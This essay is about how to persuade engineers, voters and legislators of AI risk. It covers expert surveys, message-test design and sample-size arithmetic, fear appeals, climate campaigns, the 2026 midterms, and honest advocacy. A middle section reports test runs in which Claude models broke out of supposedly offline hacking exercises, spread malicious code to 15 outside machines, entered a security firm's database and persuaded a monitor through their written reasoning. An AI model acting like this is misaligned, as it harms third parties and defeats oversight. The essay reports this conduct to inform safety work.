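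The first and third rows overlap, so at least 20 per cent of respondents must have thought both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. An advocate who wants these people to run more tests doesn't have to change their minds about how likely a catastrophe is. People interested in safety may have been more likely to answer the survey, though, so actual support is probably lower.

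Field found that respondents tended to see AI either as a controllable tool that people can switch off or as an agent that may resist control. Those who saw it as a tool were less familiar with ideas from safety research, such as *instrumental convergence*. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because a system can't achieve its goal once it is switched off. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

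Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, and that advocates should start by explaining the concepts. The evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Part of the correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and are worried because of their work. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

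The survey also tested whether a short text could change experts' minds. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts:

- an explanation of the dangers by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that was mostly about other technologies
- a dramatic scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk

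Readers liked Russell's text best, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text. A simple comparison between groups that small would usually miss any difference of less than about one point on the survey's five-point scale, so the texts may have had a moderate effect that Field couldn't detect.

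Among the respondents who explained their annoyance, one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to forecasts that extend a line on a graph. An engineer who has watched many trends level off will want to know why the forecast trend should continue.

Earlier work by Vael Gates suggests the same. Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in 2022, and Field drew the survey's statements from 42 of those interviews. In a separate pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns showed several introductory texts to 28 researchers, who preferred technical texts by people in their own field to philosophical ones. Their favourite was a series by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Steinhardt contrasts a philosophical approach, which starts from the most advanced systems imaginable,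 with an engineering approach, which starts from faults in existing systems, including small ones that will probably get worse. The study measured what researchers liked and agreed with, not whether they changed their minds or their work.

Opinion inside the leading AI companies has probably moved since these surveys. On 28 July 2026, employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. By early August, 1,324 people had signed the letter, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Willison, 2026).

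This is good evidence that many people who build AI take the long-term case seriously, but they may still be a minority. On the first evening, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These percentages rely on LinkedIn headcounts and leave out people who signed later. People can also sign without expecting extinction, because they want the option of slowing down.

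The letter appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even Sam Altman, who had long favoured fast progress, called that the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the attack led people to sign, but a real failure in a colleague's system may be more persuasive than any of Field's four texts. An advocate can point a sceptical engineer to both the incident and the respected researchers who signed.

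### One incident reported in two ways

OpenAI's admission also led Anthropic to search its own records. The company eventually found four incidents, over seven test runs, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All four happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had turned off the models' usual safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do.

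The most serious incident involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. An advocate could describe it to engineers as a fault:

During a hacking exercise, an AI model uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public site from which people install most Python software. PyPI removed the code within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already run it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security firm's database. The exercise was supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration left an internet connection open. Nobody found the connection before the run or stopped the model during it. The model's instructions wrongly said it had no internet access and didn't say which systems it could attack.

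The advocate could also describe it as a warning about future systems:

> An AI model found evidence that it was attacking real computers and carried on. It wrote that publishing its code on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet it had reached must be a simulation. In replays, stronger evidence made it acknowledge more often that its target might be real, but didn't make it attack less. The developer's pre-release tests had given no warning of anything this serious. One of the developer's monitors would probably have missed the attack, because it would have accepted the model's written reasoning. A more capable model could do far more damage, and might behave well only when it knows it is being tested.

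Both accounts are accurate, and Anthropic has published something close to each. On 30 July 2026, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). On 9 September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* took back much of that judgement because Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

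Its researchers had since shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1 per cent of the time. The July report had also cited as reassuring the case of another model, which stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When researchers replayed that moment, the model usually continued the attack.

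The two accounts suggest different repairs. The table sorts steps that Anthropic has taken or supports.

| Area | Repairs for a fault | Repairs for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Before a test | Block internet access by default, and have the model try to get out under close supervision | Set impossible tasks with mixed signs of whether the setting is real, and see whether the model stops |
| Instructions | List the permitted targets, and order the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there isn't any | Check that the model keeps obeying. A reminder of the rules stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns |
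| Monitoring | Stop any run that unexpectedly reaches the internet | Make monitors harder to persuade. One flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't |
| Training | No change | Remove exercises that reward cheating, and reward the model for stopping when a task is impossible |
| Outside the company | Set security requirements for suppliers | Let independent researchers investigate, and coordinate the pace of AI development |

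Sealing off the tests would have prevented all four incidents, so an engineer who hears only the first account might reasonably fix the network and do nothing more. That wouldn't be enough, because Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in a test where Britain's AI Security Institute had given it internet access on purpose. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. The models were in much the same situation, so the difference must come largely from the models themselves.

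A speaker who uses Anthropic's four incidents as a warning also needs to state the limits of that evidence, because an engineer who has heard that "Claude went rogue" and then reads the details will trust the speaker less. Anthropic found no sign that the models hid what they did, worked together or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan in replays where it was told plainly that the target was on the real internet. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, but two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent.

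With engineers, it is probably best to start with the open connection and then ask why the model kept going. Anyone who has investigated a failure would naturally ask this, and the question leads to the long-term worry without requiring engineers to accept that worry first.

### What changes engineers' practice

Engineers can accept the long-term worry and still build a less safe system. Anthropic's staff had heard more than most people about the dangers of AI when the company trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included early forms of the exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible. The second version's training left them out, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much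 more usable. Anthropic chose the second version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

People could make that choice without being reckless, because the evidence of danger was ambiguous and the benefit was obvious to everyone who used the model. A rule set in advance, such as delaying release if alignment scores fall, might have helped, although a fall that small might not have triggered it.

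Programmers have long agreed that security matters and neglected it anyway, so research on software security offers some guidance. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina et al., 2017) describes a study in which 20 computer science students programmed a website's registration page. The researchers told half of the students to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the others. None of the others stored them securely, even when their software came with a tool for doing so. A tool that people have to remember to switch on may do little unless someone also asks for the result.

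The timing of a request can matter as much as its content. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes a program that looks for bugs in other programs. Engineers fixed almost none of the bugs when Facebook gave them lists of bugs in existing code, but they fixed over 70 per cent when the program reported bugs in a change they had just submitted for review. They fixed more without hearing a better argument for it, because the reports arrived while they were still working on the code. This was one company's experience, not a randomised experiment, but the difference is very large.

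Checklists have a more mixed record. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals that introduced a short checklist for operations, and found that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*). Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that adopted such checklists, and found that the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could be due to chance (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*). Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Staff may also have filled in the checklist without changing how they worked. If so, people still need persuading after a safety measure is required.

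None of these studies compared a default or a checklist with an argument about how serious the danger is, so we can't tell from them how much an extinction message would add. Their findings apply best to containment, where engineers already know the right answer. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, which protects against an engineer who forgets as well as one who doesn't care.

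They carry over less well to training, because nobody has a tool that reliably identifies what will make a model misbehave. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises for problems such as rewarding cheating, and required staff to fix each one and have it certified before using it again. But reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms, and flawed exercises stayed in use. How well such reviews work depends on the reviewers' judgement, which depends partly on whether they think the danger is real.

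An advocate with limited time should therefore focus on the people who set defaults and release rules. They need a strong reason to change these, because the changes are expensive. In 2026, for example, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. The long-term case may be most useful with the managers who approve such spending, while the engineers who do the work mainly need a clear task.

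Suppose an engineer at a software company wants its AI coding agents tested more safely. The request to the team that runs the test servers could read:

> Our agents can reach the internet from the test servers. This year, a model at another company used an open connection to publish malicious code that ran on 15 outside machines. Please block outgoing connections by default and have a named person approve any exception. Before each release, we should ask the agent to try to get out, with someone watching, and hold the release if it succeeds. If an agent reaches the internet unexpectedly, the system should stop it and alert the engineer on call.

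A colleague might object that these agents only fix small bugs. The engineer can reply that the company will probably replace them with more capable ones while the servers stay the same, and that blocking the connection now is easier than remembering to do it later.

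## Testing a message and checking whether people act

An engineer who asks a team to block internet access from its test servers can check a week later whether the team did it. The effect of an article or a speech to voters is rarely that easy to check, because the people who clap, share the article or fill in a friendly survey may have agreed beforehand. To find out whether a message changed anything, an advocate has to compare its audience with similar people who never heard it.

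### The parts of a fair test

Suppose an advocate has written two emails asking people to tell their state legislator that they support incident reporting. One begins with the break-in at Hugging Face and the other with human extinction. A fair test of the emails needs five things:

1. A control group, which gets neither email, or gets one of similar length about something else. Without one, the advocate can only rank the emails, as in the MaxDiff study.
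2. Random assignment, in which a computer picks who gets what. If students get one email and pensioners the other, nobody can separate the effect of the email from the effect of age.
3. An outcome chosen in advance, such as the share of people who write to their legislator. An advocate who also looks at clicks, donations and six age groups will probably find a difference somewhere by chance.
4. A follow-up some weeks later, because effects can fade, as they did after Battiston and colleagues' warning about jobs.
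5. A count of real actions, such as letters sent, instead of people who say they would send one.

The advocate should also count everyone who was due to get an email, including people who deleted it unread. People who read to the end are unusually interested. A duller email will lose more of the less interested people, so counting only those who finish could make it look more effective than it is.

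Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) came close to this standard in *The narrative of policy change*, an experiment on climate change. They recruited about 6,000 Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change but didn't know that the United States had just passed its largest climate law. The control group watched a video about emissions that didn't mention the law. Other participants learned about the law, and half of them also watched a five-minute cartoon. In the cartoon, a woman whose dog has died in a heatwave helps organise a march that contributes to a new climate law.

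Participants then had a chance of winning $80 and could promise some of it to groups that lobby on climate, so a generous promise might cost them money. One to four days later, a different researcher's account invited them to a survey about politics in general. None of them reported noticing the connection to the earlier study. This matters because people who know what a researcher hopes to find may try to give those answers.

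News of the law did not make people do more. The cartoon raised donations by 19 per cent and made people 54 per cent more likely to look for a nearby climate march, but had no detectable effect on emails to Congress. A message can therefore raise money without prompting more emails to legislators, so an advocate who wants emails has to count them. Page and colleagues followed up within days, and only 9 per cent of their participants were Republicans, so the cartoon might be less effective over a longer period or with a sceptical audience.

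### How many people a test needs

Most tests of messages are too small. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the share of people who would agree or act anyway, and *d* is the smallest difference the advocate wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. Their sum is 2.80, and 2.80² is 7.84.

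If about half of people already support a rule and the advocate wants to detect a 3-point change, each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.03², or about 4,360 people. A test with one message and a control group therefore needs about 8,700 people, and adding a second message brings that to about 13,000. Detecting a change half that size requires four times as many people.

| Difference to detect, near 50% | People in each group |
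|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 3 points | about 4,360 |
| 1 point | about 39,200 |

Far fewer people act on a message than agree with it. In Battiston and colleagues' study, only about 3 per cent of people signed a petition on its website. A message that raised this to 4 per cent would win a third more signatures, but detecting that increase would require about 5,300 people in each group (7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01²).

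A small test can also exaggerate a message's effect. With 100 people in each group and response rates near 50 per cent, the difference between groups must reach about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the message's true effect is 3 points, any significant result in its favour will be more than four times that size. An advocate who runs ten small tests and keeps the winning message will often choose one that won by chance over a better one.

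### Two studies without a control group

Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. One text reported experts' fears, and another explained why AI systems might pursue their goals too literally. A third used an analogy about an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and the fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Afterwards, 79 per cent of readers said they were more concerned and 81 per cent said they were more in favour of regulation.

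Those figures probably overstate the effect. Wilson asked people whether the text had changed their views, which encourages them to say yes out of politeness, and 20 of the 100 were friends and family. Three of the five possible answers meant "more concerned" and only one meant "less". Wilson had no control group, so we don't know how many people would have reported more concern after reading about something else.

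The pilot was also far too small to choose between the texts. The story raised concern in 84 per cent of its readers and the text about literal goals in 72 per cent, a difference of three people with 25 readers each. By the formula above, groups that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 40 percentage points. Wilson accepts that the differences between texts were not significant, but calls it a definitive finding that such texts can change people's concern, citing a "moderate" effect size. That effect size measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it can't show that reading any of them raised concern more than reading nothing.

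Many organisations could have afforded a larger study. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants recruited online, or about $1.57 each. At that price, recruiting the 8,700 people needed to detect a 3-point difference would cost less than $14,000.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis, with ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read an article or watched a video about the danger, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning, and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

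Comparing people with their own earlier answers needs fewer participants than comparing separate groups, so the rise is probably not chance, but its cause is unclear. Participants may have raised their estimates because they could easily guess what the researchers hoped for after seeing the warning, or because they had had a few more minutes to think about a strange question. If a control group had watched a film about gardening and its average had risen from 13.5 to 16 per cent, the warning itself would account for only about 4 points of the nearly 7-point rise. The study also didn't measure how long the change lasted.

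A commenter on the summary objected to the outcome measure, arguing that an advocate shouldn't judge success by how many more people are afraid. The commenter suggested asking people whether society should fund research to make AI safe. Their answers would still be only opinions, but support for funding is closer to what an advocate wants than a higher estimate of doom.

### Attitudes, intentions and actions

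An *attitude* is what someone thinks or wants, such as support for safety tests. An *intention* is what they say they will do, and an *action* is what they do. The gaps between these can be very large. Page and colleagues cite a survey in which 28 per cent of registered American voters were willing to contact officials about climate change, but only 8 per cent said they had done so in the past year. Among Battiston and colleagues' participants, about 14 people said they would sign a petition for every one who signed.

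The table sorts the main AI studies by what they measured. It includes *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a large experiment on AI and the environment.

| What the researchers measured | AI studies |
|---|---|
| Attitudes | Hoes and Gilardi, Roniger, Menon and Zhang, Field, Battiston and colleagues, Brodeur and colleagues, Wilson, Existential Risk Observatory |
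| Intentions | Trippenbach and colleagues (which message would make people act), Toscano and Stone (voting), Battiston and colleagues (signing a petition), Brodeur and colleagues (using and buying AI products) |
| Actions | Battiston and colleagues (signatures), Schiff and Schiff (legislative offices' clicks and webinar attendance) |

The parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement also took a real action, but there was no comparison group. No study in the table compared how extinction and present-day messages affected a real action.

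Brodeur and colleagues' experiment is a good example of careful work on attitudes and intentions. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could save energy in buildings, and two read that its electricity use could rival that of whole countries. In each pair, the message came from a scientist for one group and from a news article for the other. The fifth group, the control, read nothing.

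The negative texts lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length. As in the experiment with a 400-word article about everyday harms, people's opinion of AI changed much more than their support for regulating it.

Even the 5-point result is a little shaky. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction. This was justified because they had made the prediction in advance, but the result would have just missed significance in an ordinary two-sided test. They had planned for at least 394 people per group, enough to detect a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, or about 10 points on a yes-or-no question near 50 per cent. They could easily have missed a useful effect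 of 3 points.

The negative texts made people expect to use chatbots less, but did not significantly reduce their stated preference for AI-powered thermostats or fridges. They also made people gloomier about AI's effect on humanity. The experiment included no questions about safety testing or loss of control, so it doesn't show whether complaints about electricity lead people to worry about safety. Someone who dislikes AI because of its power use may just want fewer data centres. Whether a scientist or a news article delivered the information made almost no difference, but few people would suspect either source of trying to sell something, so this doesn't settle who should warn about extinction.

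### Frightening messages about health

Public health researchers have tested warnings for more than sixty years. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages raised a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who saw such a message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the messages had no effect.

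Messages that used fear worked better when they presented the harm as severe and likely to affect the reader. They also worked better when they recommended something people only had to do once, such as getting a vaccination. Adding an *efficacy statement*, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help, made messages more effective, but those without one still had some effect. The research found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

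Some of this may well carry over to AI. Writing one email to a legislator is a one-time act, like getting a vaccination and unlike giving up smoking, and an advocate can explain how a reporting rule would catch problems early. The results also count against the idea that extinction messages do poorly because reminders of death put people off. The message explicitly mentioned death in 89 of the 248 samples, and the researchers' predictions about when this would help or hurt all failed.

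The main difference is that a tetanus jab protects the person who gets it, whereas writing to a senator makes a person no safer from AI unless many others write too and the senator listens. This makes it hard to write an honest efficacy statement about AI. Most people also accept that tetanus is real, but many don't think AI could cause extinction.

The average also combines actions with opinions, so it is weaker evidence about what people do than it seems. A later review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and adding fear made no difference. Researchers still disagree about using fear at all. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents think such messages make people defensive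 and work only in very rare cases.

### What climate campaigns found

Climate change is a closer comparison than tetanus because individuals can't solve it alone and some people doubt the danger. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of persuading people, using 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Including the control group, there were nearly 5,000 people per group, about what the formula requires to detect a 3-point difference.

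The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a fact on social media, and effort on a dull task. In the task, people searched for certain number combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page a person finished, up to eight pages.

| Outcome | Most effective approach | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer in time and place | 2.3 points |
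| Policy support | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share | Gloomy messages about the consequences | 12.1 points |
| Trees planted | None | None |

The approaches that did best on belief, policy support and sharing all reduced tree planting. One reason may be that they took the longest, so people had less patience left for the task. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for time, five other approaches seemed to increase planting. About half of the participants finished all eight pages, which left little room for improvement.

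Gloomy messages also reduced support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change. This seems to conflict with Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that fear doesn't backfire, but a health warning usually concerns the reader's own body, while a climate warning often supports taxes or rules that a sceptic already dislikes. AI warnings are probably more like climate warnings. An advocate should therefore check the results for sceptics separately, since a gain among believers can hide a loss among the people the advocate most needs to persuade.

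These effects may be larger or smaller for messages about AI. Participants' average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100, so many had little room to become more convinced. Most people have heard far less about losing control of AI, so a first good explanation might persuade them more. But more people doubt that AI could cause extinction, and most of the climate messages did little to increase doubters' support for climate policy.

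Intuition is a poor substitute for testing. Neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict how these approaches would affect tree planting in the United States. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another large comparison, found that telling people their carbon footprint, a method environmental agencies widely promote, did not change their behaviour.

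A 2016 dispute about climate campaigning is even closer to the choice between arguing from present harms and arguing from extinction. Some campaigners hoped to win over people who don't worry about the climate by talking about *co-benefits*, such as new jobs or cleaner air. Bain and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 people in 24 countries for *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*. People who thought climate action would bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act, whether or not they thought climate change was important.

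*Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with almost 1,700 Americans. According to Climate Home News, messages about prosperity, community spirit or health did not do significantly better than messages about reducing climate risks. Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep focusing on the risks.

Both findings can be true. Bain and colleagues found that people who believe in co-benefits are more willing to act, but people who like a policy may also expect it to have good side effects. Bernauer and McGrath tested whether telling people about co-benefits changes their minds, which is what a campaigner needs to know. But their samples were small. If each experiment divided its participants evenly among four messages, it could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

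Bernauer and McGrath's result is a reason not to expect too much from changing the subject when arguing for AI safety. But AI itself causes fraud and harm to children, so these are direct reasons for safety testing, whereas jobs in a solar factory are a side benefit of climate policy. People's views on AI may also be less settled than their views on climate change were in 2016. An advocate therefore has some reason to expect a larger effect, but would need to test this.

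### The 2026 midterm elections

Elections measure what millions of people actually do, so campaigners on both sides have treated the November 2026 American midterms as a verdict on AI. Two networks of *super PACs*, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before officials had called two of the races.

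| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Totals for spending by AI super PACs vary by source. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's total of only $79 million.

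On these numbers the opponents of regulation won easily, but they had spent much of their money on candidates who were going to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed campaign finance records up to late October and found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A group's success rate therefore mostly reflects how cautiously it chose which candidates to support.

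The networks spent the most on a primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not clearly a defeat for the case for safety.

In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The nickname may have contributed to her defeat, but Democrats were winning in unlikely places across the country. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes several who campaigned against data centres and won, including in Texas and Ohio. To show that AI as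 an issue helped them, one would need evidence that they gained more than similar Democrats who talked about something else. Even that comparison would be doubtful, because candidates talk about data centres in places where the centres are already unpopular.

Which frame each side used is also hard to tell, because campaign finance records show who paid to support or oppose a candidate but not what the ads said, and an ad from an AI group needn't mention AI. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries partly because spending there did more to make candidates' names known. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that in September, when the group announced $2 million for Republican Senate campaigns, it promised innovation along with policies to protect workers, families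 and communities. So voters could have heard promises of protection from both sides.

These two polls don't show whether concern about AI changed how people voted. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. But the question combined worry about electricity bills with every other worry about AI, and people often name a reason for a choice after they have made it. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) had found in January that 81 per cent of likely voters in ten closely fought House districts wanted guardrails on AI. With a majority that large, supporters of guardrails must have made up much of the vote for both candidates.

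Before the election, Common Dreams reported a poll by two groups, one of which campaigns for AI regulation. About three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate with money from AI super PACs. Most candidates who had this money still won. Many were in safe seats, and few voters know who paid for an ad, so the poll is a poor guide to how people voted.

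The votes on data centres are better evidence of action than answers to a pollster. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But they were deciding whether to have a large building nearby, and they might vote differently on whether a company should test a model for signs of deception. On election night, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology bosses of building bunkers while warning that their own products could end humanity. Ossoff won decisively, but he said this in his victory speech, after people had voted, so the remark can't explain how they voted.

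A campaign group could learn much more by choosing at random which precincts receive its ads, then comparing the vote totals that officials publish for each precinct, since individual ballots are secret. The test would have to be large, because people in the same precinct tend to vote alike and each extra voter there adds less information. If precincts have 500 voters and 5 per cent of the variation in votes lies between precincts, the test needs 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26, times as many voters as one that assigns voters individually. Detecting a 3-point difference would then take about 113,000 voters, or 226 precincts, in each group, which either network could have afforded. Adjusting for the previous election's results would reduce the number needed.

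## What each kind of argument costs

An experiment across precincts could show that ads about children win more votes than ads about extinction, but not whether the resulting law would help prevent loss of control, or how voters would feel when they learned what mainly worried the people who paid for the ads. A message that wins votes can still make voters trust its speaker less, or lead to a law that does little about the danger.

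### Laws that follow from present harms

If a bill's sponsors talk about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide, they will naturally write rules for products that children use, such as age checks. Those rules could easily miss unreleased models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

The argument can also stop working once companies fix the problem. If good parental controls make such deaths very rare, a legislator who supported testing only to protect children has little reason to keep the requirement. Arguments about reliability have a similar weakness. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Trump's adviser David Sacks says the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. If ordinary faults were the only concern, Sacks would have a point, because customers can stop buying a faulty product. They may not be able to do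 that after a catastrophe, but an advocate who says so is now arguing about the larger danger.

Nate Soares thinks advocates also lose credibility when they avoid the subject. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published shortly before the book came out in 2025, he argues that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a belief and take it less seriously. They also notice when a speaker asks for far too little given the danger described, which makes the speaker seem "fishy".

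Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where the other guests were urged to speak their minds but said little more than that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years. The guests had softened their message out of caution, but the official was more worried than they sounded.

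The dinner is a single case, and Soares's other political example is harder to interpret. He had advised the drafters of California's SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. He then noticed politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance describing AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a gift to big companies, and concluded that they hadn't understood the danger. A friend who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares admits that the evidence doesn't favour either reading. He also describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, which leaves out the stronger duties that companies fought.

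The book's reception is somewhat better evidence. Soares recalls approaching about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised by who was willing to endorse the book. But nobody tested a milder book for comparison, and praising a book doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law. Most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. So candour seems to do less harm in private than many advocates fear. Public support is harder to get, though ControlAI has won it from some British parliamentarians.

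An advocate can also explain why a request is small. A doctor who fears a patient will have a heart attack may first ask for a blood test, and the patient doesn't conclude that the doctor is hiding something. An advocate who says "This rule won't be enough, but we need the information first" gives a good answer to Soares's complaint.

### Sincere reasons and main reasons

People who lead with present harms often reply that a reason can be sincere without being the speaker's main reason. A cyclist who mostly wants a quicker ride to work may argue for a new bike lane by talking to shopkeepers about customers and to parents about safety. The shopkeepers can't complain of deceit as long as the cyclist believes the lane will bring them customers and cares at least a little whether it does.

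A reasonable standard is that the speaker believes the reason is true and would support the request even if it were the only reason. Suppose three people each ask a senator to require testing before release, and all three open with the example of the teenager and the chatbot.

A school nurse asking a senator to support AI testing has looked after pupils who depend on chatbots, but worries more about people losing control of AI. The nurse would support testing for the pupils' sake alone, so opening with them is honest. But if the nurse later asks for a clause about models that resist shutdown, the senator will wonder how that helps the pupils, and the nurse will have to explain the fear of losing control.

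Arguing from a listener's concerns is fine if the speaker doesn't pretend to share them equally. Suppose a mathematician argues to a senator for AI testing by citing a boy's death linked to a chatbot. The mathematician thinks such deaths are terrible but rare, and wouldn't spend an afternoon on a law that only prevented them. Everything the mathematician says about the chatbot may be true, but "I'm here because of what happened to that boy" would be false. It would also mislead the senator, who might offer a bill limited to children's apps and be puzzled when the mathematician lost interest. The mathematician could instead say, "Testing would help protect teenagers, which I know matters to you. My own main worry is that companies will lose control of these systems."

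A lobbyist also fears only loss of control. The senator asks whether the bill is really about AI taking over the world, and the lobbyist laughs and says no. That is a lie, even if the story about the teenager is true. Changing the subject isn't much better, because the senator will probably take it as a no. The lobbyist is also easy to catch, since people in AI safety tend to publish what they believe. If a reporter finds an old article by the lobbyist about extinction, the senator will look foolish for having vouched for the bill, and may then refuse to meet the nurse.

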